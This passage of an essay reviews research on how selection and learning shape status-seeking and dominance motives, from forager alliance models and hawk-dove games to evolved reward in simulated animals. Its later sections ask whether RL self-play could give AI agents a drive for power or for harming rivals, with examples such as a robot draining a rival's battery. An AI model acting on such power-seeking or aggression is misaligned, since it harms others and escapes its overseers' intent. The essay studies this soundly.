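Gavrilets and colleagues then added births and deaths to their model. In one version, successful individuals are more likely to become parents, and children inherit their parents' friends and enemies. Several alliances coexist if children inherit few of these ties. If they inherit most of them, the largest alliance grows because its members win more fights and have more children, who then join it. Within several generations, it can include everyone, even though a winner's share of the prize shrinks as the winning side grows. Members then have very similar success despite large differences in strength. In some runs, this equality is temporary because the alliance breaks up in internal quarrels after absorbing the last outsider it could fight.

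The model shows that sharper memory and awareness could have turned an ape-like hierarchy into an egalitarian band quite quickly. Gavrilets and colleagues acknowledge that no one has established whether apes and humans lie on opposite sides of the threshold. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* points out that the model's affinities have no explicit link to language, which many think was important in the change. That paper's own model is different but also produces a sudden shift to equality, so at least the suddenness does not depend on one set of assumptions.

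Individuals in the egalitarian group start as many conflicts as before because the model fixes that rate, and nothing in the model makes anyone less competitive. Equal outcomes are therefore compatible with an undiminished desire to outrank others. Boehm's account seems to require something like this desire, since a group has little need to watch for bullies if nobody is tempted to bully others.

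### Does status pay?

All these accounts depend on high status having led, in some way, to more descendants. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) is the broadest test of this, combining 288 statistical results from 46 studies. It excluded industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine obscure the link between status and reproduction. Status was measured by physical size and strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by measures ranging from the number of wives to the number of surviving children.

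The average association was 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. It was much the same whichever measure of status a study used. It varied more with the measure of reproduction, and with whether the society allowed men several wives:

| Association of men's status with | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
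| mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| lower child mortality | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "quality" of wife (such as age or productivity) | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status seems to help men mainly by giving them more children, and much less by keeping those children alive.

Among male nonhuman primates, the average association between rank and mating success was 0.80. Both averages are in Fisher's z, a transformed scale that nearly matches ordinary correlations at small values but not at large ones. Converted back, the human correlation is still about 0.19 and the primate one is about 0.66. Rank therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation in mating success among male nonhuman primates, while status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success among men. Levelling coalitions could explain the gap. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also mention people's dependence on each other for food, a greater need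 for men to guard their mates, and women's choices.

*Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) examined whether people gain status by helping others or by threatening them. In 14 countries, 2,751 people had rated how much each of 240 traits, acts and events, such as being strong, doing charity work or being nasty to others, would raise or lower someone's status in the eyes of peers. Separate groups of Americans, 425 people in all, rated how strongly each item suggested that a person was able or willing to benefit others, or able or willing to harm them.

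Each of the four qualities was associated with higher status when considered alone. When Durkee and colleagues put all four in one statistical model, the ability and willingness to benefit others had clear effects, with standardised coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had a small effect for men (0.11) and no reliable effect for women (0.06), and willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either. On this reading, a strong man gains status because his strength is useful to the group. Durkee and colleagues conclude that harming people without benefiting anyone does not reliably raise status in established groups.

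Zeng and colleagues object that the question favoured prestige, because raters judged effects on "status and reputation" and some translations used a word for prestige. The ratings of benefit and harm also overlapped so much that the model could not separate their effects well. Reanalyses that tried to correct for this found an important role for dominance, though a smaller one than for prestige. In real groups, by contrast, members' ratings of each other's dominance and prestige are usually close to uncorrelated.

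The objection about wording seems right, and it limits what the study can show. Durkee and colleagues measured what people think earns status, but coercion can work without earning any. An extortionist may have a terrible reputation and still get his way, because dominance doesn't need approval. Research that followed groups over time does give their conclusion some support. In those groups, seeming dominant helped people gain status early on, but the effect faded, while the effect of prestige lasted.

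Zeng and colleagues reanalysed von Rueden and Jaeggi's data to show that dominance also affects reproduction. They used physical formidability as a proxy for dominance and hunting success as a proxy for prestige. Formidability had an association of 0.18 with surviving children, compared with 0.30 for hunting success. But von Rueden and Jaeggi had warned that size and strength reflect both dominance and prestige, since people often prefer larger men as leaders and allies. Studies that measure fear directly would be better evidence. In one such study, among the Chabu of Ethiopia, men whom others feared had more wives, but not clearly more surviving children.

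### From a payoff to a motive

Even a solid link between status and number of children doesn't show that selection produced a desire for status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's data concern the status men had, and a good hunter may have status without caring about it. Suppose that wanting status correlates at 0.3 with having it, and that having it correlates at 0.19 with reproductive success. If the desire affects reproduction only through status, its correlation with reproductive success is the product, about 0.06. Selection that weak can still greatly change a population over many generations, but only if the desire is heritable, and none of these studies measured its heritability.

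It is also uncertain whether high status causes men to have more children. A man with many children and in-laws has more allies, which may be why he is influential. A general advantage such as good health could also raise both his standing and his fertility.

High-status families also need not have out-reproduced others generation after generation. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that people may instead share adaptations that adjust their behaviour to their own strength or intelligence, which vary for other reasons. In that case, an ambitious man and an unambitious one could have the same inherited psychology and differ only in strength or intelligence.

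The data also cover only men, while Anderson and colleagues found that status mattered to both sexes. The effect of status on women's reproduction is less well studied and seems to vary more. In rich countries with small families, it is often negative. Women and men may also gain status in different ways. In a Canadian study of single-sex groups, women who seemed dominant were less likeable to other women (a correlation of −0.24), while among men the correlation was close to zero (0.08). Evolved differences or norms about how women should behave could explain this. A theory based purely on men's competition for wives does not easily explain why women care about status. West-Eberhard's wider idea of social selection explains it better, since women also compete for food, allies and help with children.

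Culture changes both what earns status and what status brings. The anthropologist William Irons observed that most societies define success as achieving things that make biological success likely, such as owning herds or land, or hunting well. Because these things vary between societies, a desire for whatever one's neighbours admire would serve people better than a fixed desire to fight. But where children's prospects depend on inherited wealth, people who invest in status may have fewer children. They could be acting on a motive that evolved under different conditions, or responding sensibly to what their society rewards.

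Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant difference among four types of society in how strongly men's status was associated with their reproductive success. The association was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow crops in gardens, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and 0.29 among herders. The forager result matters because humans lived by foraging for most of their history. If egalitarian foragers had allowed nobody to profit from rank, selection for seeking it should have been weak until farming began. The forager estimate rests on 64 results and could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.32, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Foragers studied in recent times may also differ from ancient ones. Some had contact with Christian missions, which partly explains why they were monogamous, and some may have been more egalitarian because others had pushed them onto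 poor land.

Still, the result makes sense given what foragers punish. They ridicule a man who gives orders, but a man who brings in meat attracts allies, sharing partners and more fertile, productive wives. Under such norms, esteem is still rewarded but open domination is dangerous. Over many generations, this would favour people who want to be admired and who are careful not to look as if they want to be in charge. Zeng and colleagues draw the darker conclusion that our capacity for dominance adapted to these norms by becoming more subtle. For example, older children and adolescents who combine coercion with helpfulness are the most successful at getting what they want.

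### Does it matter how many others seek status?

The correlations between status and number of children show that status has a reproductive benefit, but not whether the benefit of seeking it rises or falls as more people seek it, which is what frequency dependence would mean here.

Suppose two men compete for one influential position (the numbers here are made up). Each will have four children, plus two more if he gets the position. If neither strives for it, each has an even chance and averages five children. Striving guarantees the position against a man who doesn't strive, but uses up resources equal to half a child. A lone striver therefore has 5.5 children and his rival has four. If both strive, they average 4.5, which is still more than the four either would have by giving up. Striving adds half a child whatever the rival does, so it spreads until everyone strives and averages 4.5 children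 instead of five.

If two strivers also fight, and the fight reduces each man's total by a further 0.75, they average 3.75, so a man who faces a striver does better to give up. Striving is then the better choice only while fewer than two-thirds of men strive, and selection leads to a mixture with exactly that share of strivers, as in the hawk-dove game. In both cases, the man who gets the position has more children than the man who doesn't, so a survey of rank and family size would show a benefit to status either way.

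Most of what is known about frequency dependence in human status therefore comes from models and short experiments. In the alliance model, a large alliance is more successful because of its size, and its success attracts more members. In the dots experiment, having followers helped a person gain more. Both show positive feedback, but neither measured how many children real people had or varied how many people want rank.

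Field data offer some hints that the benefits of seeking status depend on social conditions. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whether influential men have more children depends on how far their village is from the market town. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not, although both peoples grew crops in the Amazon and had similar politics. One possible reason is that men may benefit less from violence where more men are violent, but the two societies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that. A proper test would compare many communities, or follow one over time, and record both how many men competed for rank and how well the winners did.

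## When selection produces a motive and not just a behaviour

Where seeking rank leads to more descendants, genes could produce the seeking in two ways. They could fix the behaviour itself, so that an animal charges at any rival smaller than itself. Or they could make something about winning feel good, so that the animal learns how to win. Only the second kind of animal has a motive, and only it would try something new when its usual tactic stopped working.

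### What genes set and what the animal learns

Neuroscientists often describe motivation as having two levels. Selection shapes which experiences an animal finds rewarding or punishing, and the animal learns during its life which actions lead to them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* illustrates this with food. Animals have evolved taste receptors that make sweet or salty food rewarding when their bodies need it. An animal that lacks a nutrient also feels better some time after eating a food that contains it, and can learn to seek out its flavour, so animals don't need a separate sensor for every vitamin.

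A reward in this sense is a signal in the brain. In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, gives the example of a mouse eating cheese. If the mouse is hungry, eating the cheese causes reward signals, but the cheese itself is not a reward.

An innate reward is most useful when the real benefit comes too late to learn from. A ram that wins fights in autumn has lambs in spring, and nothing in his experience connects the two. For him to learn to compete, something more immediate has to be rewarding, such as a rival backing off. A fixed tendency to attack would do less well, because attacking works only against some opponents, and which ones depends on who else is in the group.

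### Simulating the evolution of a reward for aggression

Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew*, simulated both levels together. Each population had 500 groups, and in each group eight members of one sex competed for rank. Their fighting ability varied at random and was not heritable. Whenever two of them met, each acted either aggressively or submissively in every round. They reproduced only after the contests were over, and those of higher rank had more offspring on average.

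The animals learned by actor-critic reinforcement learning, a standard method in AI. The critic is an estimate of how much reward to expect, and the actor is a set of preferences among actions. After each round, the learner compares the reward it got, $R$, with the estimate, $\hat{v}$. If $R-\hat{v}$ is positive, the round went better than expected, so the learner raises its estimate and becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. If the difference is negative, it does the reverse.

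In the simulation, acting aggressively brought a perceived reward, $v$. If the opponent was aggressive too, they fought, and each suffered a penalty of roughly $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is how much stronger it was than the other. The penalty is 1 against an equal, 0.61 against an opponent weaker by half a unit, and 1.65 against one stronger by half a unit. If $v$ is 0.95, an animal gets 0.95 when it attacks an opponent that submits, but 0.95 − 1.65, or −0.70, when it fights one stronger by half a unit. After enough fights with the stronger opponent, it learns to submit to that opponent.

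The reward $v$ affected reproduction only by changing what the animals learned, and so how much they fought and what rank they reached. The animals inherited $v$ and the other learning traits, including learning rates, the initial preference for aggression, and how far lessons about one opponent carried over to others. Small mutations changed these traits over 5,000 generations, and Leimar and Bshary repeated the simulation at least 100 times for each of six sets of conditions.

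The conditions differed in the scale of competition. When competition is purely local, a group produces the same number of offspring no matter which members are the parents, so the top animal could in principle be the parent of them all. When competition is purely global, an animal's success depends on how many offspring it produces compared with the whole population, and it gains almost nothing if a group-mate fails. In half of the conditions, injuries also made animals worse parents.

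Another heritable trait was interference, meaning how strongly an animal reduced the reproduction of those ranked below it, at some cost to its own. In nature, this could be a male chasing lower-ranked males away from females, or a female keeping others out of a good feeding area. The average values that evolved were:

| Scale of competition | Reward for aggression | Reward, if injuries harm parenting | Interference | Interference, if injuries harm parenting |
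|---|---|---|---|---|
| global | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| half local | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| local | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6.76 | 6.51 |

The differences in reward have a large effect on which fights are worth having, even though they look small. Leaving aside random variation, a fight is rewarding overall only if $e^{-d}$ is less than $v$. When $v$ is 0.95, an animal needs to be stronger than its opponent by 0.05 units, a tenth of the standard deviation in fighting ability. When $v$ is 0.57, it needs an advantage of 0.56, more than one standard deviation. The animals with the lowest reward fought about a tenth as much as those with the highest.

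Harm to parenting greatly reduced the evolved reward under global competition but barely changed it under local competition. One likely reason is that a fight injures both sides, and a shared injury sets an animal back less when only its standing within its group counts.

Under local competition, the weight animals gave to general lessons from past fights, as opposed to lessons about a particular opponent, also rose from about 0.08 to 0.25. In all six conditions, the animals' evolved initial preferences imply at least a 98% chance of attacking a new opponent that seemed equally strong, so they mainly had to learn when to stop attacking.

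In their other 2022 paper, Leimar and Bshary varied how much of a group's reproduction depended on rank, from a fifth to all of it. They also varied how that portion was divided, from shares that fell evenly from the top rank to the bottom to the top animal getting everything. The learning traits evolved differently in each case. Animals generally fought more and suffered more damage when more reproduction depended on rank and when the benefits went mostly to the top. Middle-ranked animals fought most, though those at the bottom often suffered the worst damage. When fighting carried no penalty, no hierarchy formed, because no animal backed down.

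In these simulations, selection responds to social conditions by adjusting something that works like a motive. But the reward is for acting aggressively, not for holding rank. The modellers also decided in advance that aggression would work through reward, while interference would be a fixed behaviour that an animal carried out without finding it rewarding. The results show how selection would tune an existing motive, but not whether it would produce one.

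### When harming a rival pays

Simple arithmetic explains why local competition favours interference. Suppose that each of $N$ animals in a group would have the same number of offspring. One of them then does something that costs it $c$ offspring and costs one of its $N-1$ rivals $h$. Its own payoff falls by $c$, and the average payoff of its rivals falls by $h/(N-1)$. Its relative payoff therefore changes by

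$-c+\dfrac{h}{N-1}$,

which is positive when $h>c(N-1)$.

With two animals, harming a rival raises the attacker's relative payoff whenever the rival loses more than the attacker does. With 21, the rival has to lose more than 20 times as much, because the 19 bystanders share the benefit of weakening it without losing anything themselves. For example, if the attacker gives up one offspring to deprive a rival of one and a half, its relative payoff rises by 0.5 in a pair but falls by 0.925 in a group of 21.

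The same condition holds if selection depends on an animal's share of a fixed number of offspring. If each animal would otherwise have had $W$, the attacker's share becomes $(W-c)/(NW-c-h)$, which is larger than $1/N$ exactly when $h>c(N-1)$. Under global competition, the rivals are the whole population. Leimar and Bshary's simulations had 4,000 competitors, so an attack would raise the attacker's share only if the victim lost more than 3,999 times as much as the attacker.

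Group size matters less if one act can harm every rival. If the attacker loses $c$ and each rival loses $h$, the attacker's payoff relative to its rivals changes by $h-c$, whatever the group size. This helps explain why strong interference could evolve in groups of eight, since a top-ranked animal interfered with all seven others. The act also has to be effective and cause the attacker little loss. When Leimar and Bshary made interference much more harmful to the attacker and less harmful to its victims, it almost disappeared, even under fully local competition.

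Leimar and Bshary point out that this interference resembles spite but is not spite in the kin selection sense, because the animals are unrelated. The interfering animal gives up some breeding opportunities but gains a larger share of the group's offspring, so it benefits overall.

A spiteful motive could evolve for the same reason. An animal that found its rivals' losses rewarding would harm them without having to work out its share of anything. Such a motive would be useful in small, closed groups and harmful where competition was wide. Once common, it would also leave everyone worse off, because when two animals harm each other, each loses $c+h$ and neither gains an advantage over the other. Population-based training is the machine counterpart of this kind of selection.

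### A visible taste for fighting

Economists have studied a different way selection can favour a motive. In their models, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines number of offspring, and the preferences of individuals with more offspring spread. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, trace this "indirect evolutionary approach" to the economist Werner Güth, who developed it partly with Menahem Yaari. The approach's central result is that selection can favour individuals who want something other than offspring, if what they want changes how others treat them.

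The hawk-dove game shows how this works, again with a prize worth 2 and an injury worth −6. Ordinary animals care only about their payoff, and when they meet each other, each escalates a third of the time and averages 0.67. Now add a fighter that enjoys fighting so much that it always escalates, and suppose others can see this. An ordinary animal facing a fighter does best to retreat and get 0, because fighting back would average −2. The fighter therefore gets 2 each time.

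The advantage shrinks as fighters become common, because two fighters average −2 when they meet. If $x$ is the share of fighters, a fighter averages $2(1-x)-2x$ and an ordinary animal averages $0.67(1-x)$. These are equal when fighters make up 40% of the population. The taste for fighting spreads to that point even though it lowers the average animal's payoff from 0.67 to 0.4.

Deciding to fight only when fighting is worthwhile would not have the same effect. If a calculating animal threatens to fight and its opponent stands firm, it does better to back down, and an opponent that knows this has reason to stand firm. An animal that wants the fight for its own sake has no such reason to retreat, so its preference works as a commitment. A shopkeeper who is furious enough to chase every thief down the street, even over a bar of chocolate, may lose less to theft than one who first asks whether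 the chase is worth it.

If others cannot see the taste, the advantage disappears, because ordinary animals can respond only to the overall rate at which opponents escalate. As fighters spread, ordinary animals escalate less, which keeps that rate at a third. At that rate, hawks and doves do equally well, so fighters do no better than anyone else. If fighters exceed a third of the population, they do worse.

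However, visibility need not favour indiscriminate fighters in the long run. Some animals might have a taste for fighting everyone except those who share that taste. While rare, such an animal does as well as an ordinary fighter, and whenever it meets one of its own kind, they settle peacefully and average 1 each. This taste can take over the population, and the fighting then stops. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general version of this result. If individuals can see each other's preferences and any preference can arise, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give a higher average payoff. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be one where nobody could gain by acting differently, as in the ordinary hawk-dove game.

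Visible spite can be an advantage for the same reason as a visible taste for fighting. Alex Possajennikov showed in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences* (2000) that such spite can be stable in games where one player's toughness leads the other to hold back. In games where one player's effort encourages the other's, selection tends to favour some altruism.

Real animals cannot read each other's preferences directly, and a weakly motivated animal would gain by looking fierce. Leimar and McNamara recount that early game theorists therefore expected animals not to signal their intentions reliably. Later work by the biologist Magnus Enquist suggested that bluffing can backfire, because the bluffer risks an attack from an opponent that is prepared to fight. Observations of birds support the idea that more motivated individuals use stronger threats, but the details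 of their displays do not closely match the models.

Others may not need to see an individual's preference if they can learn from its effects. McNamara and colleagues simulated small groups whose members played hawk-dove repeatedly and learned which action brought them more. With a prize worth 2 and an injury worth −4, a group of ten typically settled into five hawks and five doves. No member could gain by switching, yet the hawks did better. Each hawk averaged 0.67 across its possible opponents, four hawks and five doves, while each dove averaged 0.44 across five hawks and four doves.

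Every animal would therefore prefer to be one of the hawks. McNamara and colleagues gave a single animal a bias that made the prize seem more valuable than it was. It played hawk more often, even when dove would have earned more at that moment. The others earned less from playing hawk and learned to play it less often, and the biased animal gained more from this than it lost. When the bias could evolve, it quickly settled at a stable level, which was substantial in small groups. In large groups, one animal has little influence on what the others learn, and the gap between hawks and doves also shrinks, to only about 0.02 with 100 members.

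McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, give an example that shows the effect without a simulation. Five players repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns a point for every other player who chose the opposite action. If all choose at random, each averages 2. Now let one player always choose the second action, while the other four adjust until both actions bring them the same. If each of the four chooses the second action with probability $p$, then

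$3p+1=3(1-p)$,

where the left side is what a learner earns from the first action and the right side what it earns from the second. So $p$ is one third. The stubborn player now averages $4\times\frac{2}{3}$, or 2.67, while the learners still average 2.

This player could be stubborn because it overvalues the second action or chooses it out of habit. McNamara and colleagues simulated both possibilities. In one version, selection acted on how rewarding an action seemed. In the other, it acted only on how likely an animal was to choose the action before it had learned anything. The results were similar. Competition among learners therefore favours stubborn animals, but a habit may serve them as well as a strong desire. A desire has the clearer advantage when circumstances keep changing, since a habit is tied to one action.

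Such biases can also affect cooperation. Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, simulated partners learning how much to put into a joint project. They found that animals can evolve to overestimate the cost of contributing, so they contribute less and their partners partly make up the difference. Biases can also differ within a population. In some of the 2024 simulations, where animals could either find food or take it from finders, the population split into a type that overvalued stolen food, a type that overvalued food it had found, and a type that was nearly unbiased. The pressure to split was very weak in the hawk-dove game, though.

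### Do humans have an innate drive for status?

These models show how selection could favour wanting to win. Researchers disagree about whether selection gave humans an innate desire for status, because people might also learn to want status from experience.

Byrnes thinks much of the desire is innate. He describes the brain as running a reinforcement learning algorithm whose reward function includes dozens of innate drives, some of them social. One of these, "Approval Reward", makes people want their friends and idols to like them, find them impressive and give them credit for helping. He also proposes a "Sympathy Reward", a "Schadenfreude Reward" for seeing enemies suffer, and a "Provocation Reward" for picking fights with them.

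Which of these applies depends on whether the brain treats someone as a friend or an enemy, and that can change. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines two sisters whose parents have to choose one dinner for both. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice's brain starts to treat Beth more as an enemy, and punishing Beth becomes more appealing. Byrnes acknowledges that he has not worked out the mechanism behind this shift in detail.

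Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive to lead. In a comment on his essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes prestige-seeking mainly to Approval Reward, which is not a drive for rank as such, and dominance-seeking mainly to a different social drive, which he has thought about less. If he is right, the desire for admiration and the desire for control have separate origins. His account would also explain why skilled people enjoy deference, which Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige explains less well than why others defer to them.

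The alternative is that people learn to want status because it is useful for almost everything. A child soon discovers that popular children choose the games and that adults help the children they like. This explanation is simpler because it needs no dedicated circuit for approval. It also easily accounts for why people pursue whatever their own society rewards, but Byrnes's account can explain that too, because people with an innate desire for approval would still have to learn what their neighbours approve of.

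A possibility between these two is that people learn to value status but then value it for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews experiments in which animals acquired new rewards like this. In one, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the rats associate the sugar water with sickness, so they no longer had reason to want it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so the cue itself had become rewarding. They had not pressed the lever during the earlier training, so habit doesn't explain the result.

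Rigoli argues that people also take on goals by imitating others who pursue them. People could come to want status for its own sake in either way, so the desire for it could be a drive without being innate. Approval regularly comes before food, help and safety, much as the cue came before the sugar water, and children grow up among people who already want to be admired.

Two kinds of evidence are therefore necessary, one to show that people value status as an end and another to show that the desire for it is innate. For the first, researchers could do to status what the experiment did to sugar water. They could put people in a setting where status clearly brings nothing, such as an anonymous group that will never meet again, and see whether they still try to impress. If they do, and find new ways to do it, they probably value status for its own sake. But this would not show that the desire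 is innate, because the rats' desire for the cue passed the same kind of test and was learned.

Evidence about development would be more useful for telling whether the desire for status is innate or learned. An innate drive could appear before a child has had much chance to learn what status brings, and its strength should not depend closely on how much status has brought. If people learn the desire, those who grew up where approval rarely led to anything should care less about it. Rigoli concludes that humans do have innate social motives, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness to adults, share attention with them and spontaneously help. But these are motives to bond and cooperate, not to rank above others, so the developmental evidence supports something like Approval Reward better than it supports a drive to dominate.

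Another test would separate liking someone from finding them useful. On Byrnes's account, praise from an admired friend with no influence should matter more than praise from a disliked stranger who could help one's career. If people value approval only for what it brings, they should prefer the stranger's praise. If they acquired a taste for approval through learning, their preference should depend on whose approval has benefited them in the past.

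Sociopaths may be the most informative comparison. Byrnes thinks that, in at least one typical kind of sociopath, Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward are very weak, while the drive behind dominance-seeking may be strong. Prestige would still be useful to such people, so if people wanted prestige only because it is useful, these sociopaths should learn to want it like everyone else. Byrnes's account predicts that they will seek admiration only when it gets them something, but may keep trying to dominate others even when they gain nothing by it.

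## How self-play resembles selection within a group, and where it differs

In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, each animal learned during its life which fights were worth having, and over generations selection changed what the animals found rewarding. An agent in self-play normally only learns, because its designers fix the reward. But learning from reward can follow the same equation as natural selection, so learning and selection have more in common than this difference suggests.

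### The equation they share

Evolutionary game theory uses the replicator equation to describe how a population changes. If $x_a$ is the share of the population that plays strategy $a$, then

$\dot{x}_a=x_a(u_a-\bar{u})$,

where $\dot{x}_a$ is the rate at which that share grows, $u_a$ is the strategy's average payoff against the current population, and $\bar{u}$ is the average payoff of everyone. In the hawk-dove game with a prize worth 2 and an injury worth −6, hawks that make up a tenth of the population earn 1.6 and the average animal earns 0.97. The share of hawks therefore grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.63, or 0.063. Growth stops when hawks reach a third of the population and earn no more than the average.

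*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) compares this with a single learner that plays a game repeatedly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the learning rule. When the learner takes action $a$ and gets a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1, it adds $\alpha u(1-\pi_a)$ to $\pi_a$, its probability of taking that action again, and subtracts $\alpha u\pi_b$ from $\pi_b$, the probability of each other action $b$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

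The learner's probability of taking $a$ rises when it takes $a$ and falls when it takes anything else. On average, the change is

$\pi_a\,\alpha u_a(1-\pi_a)-\sum_{b\neq a}\pi_b\,\alpha u_b\,\pi_a=\alpha\,\pi_a(u_a-\bar{u})$,

which is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. Börgers and Sarin proved that as the steps become very small, the learner's path over any fixed period approaches the one the equation predicts. A learner that never reproduces can therefore change in the same way as a population whose members do. Some learning rules also push the agent to keep trying every action, which has the same effect in the equation as mutation.

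Most modern agents learn by policy gradient methods. The agent has a score for each action, and actions with higher scores are more probable. Training changes the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) analyzed this update in a simple game with one decision. Under the replicator equation, the score of action $a$ would change in proportion to $u_a-\bar{u}$. Under the ordinary policy gradient, it changes in proportion to $\pi_a(u_a-\bar{u})$, so the action's own probability counts a second time. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, removes the extra factor and follows the replicator equation in such games.

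The policy gradient is slowest, relative to the replicator equation, when an action is rare. If there are two actions and one has probability $p$, the policy gradient shifts the balance between them $2p(1-p)$ times as fast as the replicator equation does. It is half as fast when the actions are equally likely, but about a fiftieth as fast when one has a probability of 1%.

Hennes and colleagues showed the effect in a coin game where the learner wins by matching its opponent, which plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. A learner that followed a step-by-step version of the replicator equation adapted quickly, and its shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed nearly constant however long the game was. The policy gradient learner had almost stopped playing tails by the time the opponent switched, and its shortfall grew with the length of the game.

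The ordinary policy gradient also favours strategies that are already common. Under the replicator equation, two equally successful strategies stay in the same ratio. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in a simple model of policy gradient training, the more common of two strategies tied for the highest reward gains on the other. An agent that starts out somewhat aggressive could therefore become much more so, even if a peaceful strategy would earn just as much.

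The replicator equation is an idealisation for large neural networks, as *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out, but it can still be useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a replicator-type equation to forecast how a language model's behaviour would change during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behaviour was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. The equation predicted the changes better than starting frequency alone.

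### What the equation says about motives

The replicator equation tracks how common a behaviour is, regardless of what produces it. A delivery robot that drains its rival's battery counts as a hawk whether it acts from habit, as a means to another goal, or from a drive. If robots of these three kinds behave identically in training, the equation gives none of them an advantage. It can therefore explain why competition makes aggressive behaviour more common, but not what motivates the resulting agent.

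Barzdukas and colleagues showed that the reward a model receives in training may determine little about how it behaves elsewhere. They first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On identical questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero, although this stage of training had included no questions with that label and had not rewarded refusing. Because the researchers had built both characters into the model, the experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

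A trait can also spread without helping to earn reward, as long as it tends to accompany something that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, a general equation for evolutionary change, applies to this kind of training. If the trait is a fixed property of each output, its average level changes by

$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$,

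where $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. In one experiment, they trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model. A drive for power could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany good play.

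Training on diverse tasks may favor a general motive over a collection of habits. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, an essay on reinforcement learning, reasoning about how to get reward can come to dominate training even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are diverse enough. This is probably because the reasoning works in many kinds of task, while each habit works in only one. Rivals that keep learning could supply some of this diversity, because tactics that beat one opponent may fail against the next. However, the motive in the model is for reward, and a desire for power would have the same advantage only if power were useful in most of the tasks.

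### One network on both sides

Because ordinary self-play never changes the reward, a drive for power would have to form inside the network that training adjusts.

In self-play, one network plays both sides, so the competitors are not separate individuals. After a game, the learning algorithm makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely in that same network. Both sides play the next game with the updated network, so the winner doesn't replace the loser.

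A network playing the hawk-dove game against itself would still learn to escalate some of the time. With the same prize and injury as before, a network that escalates with probability $p$ on both sides averages $1-3p^2$ per side, which is highest when it never escalates. But the usual learning algorithm evaluates each side's actions only by that side's reward and treats the opponent's behaviour as given. While $p$ is below a third, escalating earns a higher reward than holding back, so $p$ rises to a third and the average falls from 1 to 0.67, as it would under natural selection.

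Garrido-Merchán concludes that designers who want less fighting must change the value of the prize or the penalty for conflict. But they could also reward each side for the total earned by both, and the network would then learn not to escalate.

Self-play removes one reason for harming others, except in zero-sum games. Selection in a small group can favour an animal that gives up some offspring to deprive a rival of more, because this improves its relative reproductive success. In self-play where each side's reward is its own payoff, an act that lowers the agent's payoff and brings it no later benefit becomes rarer, however much it harms the opponent. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's loss is the agent's gain, so training still rewards harm.

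Agents in self-play also do not die or leave offspring. An animal killed in a fight has no more young, but an agent that loses gets an update and plays again. If a rival drains a delivery robot's battery, the robot could start the next game with a full one. Surviving is useful to the robot only to the extent that survival earns it more reward within the game.

Training can also assign credit more precisely than natural selection, which depends on an animal's total number of surviving offspring, so a harmful habit can persist for a long time in animals that are otherwise successful. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compares two common learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a card game. PPO estimates how each move changed the chance of winning, so it can discourage a bad move even in a game the agent won. GRPO is closer to natural selection because it gives every move in a game the same credit,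 based on how the result compares with the agent's other games. If the agent wins 10 of 16 games, every move in a won game gets +0.78 and every move in a lost game gets −1.29.

An inner drive to win is probably less necessary when training credits the specific actions that helped. A ram's lambs are born months after his fights, but an agent that gets credit for each useful attack could learn when to attack without wanting to win.

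### Separate learners and leagues

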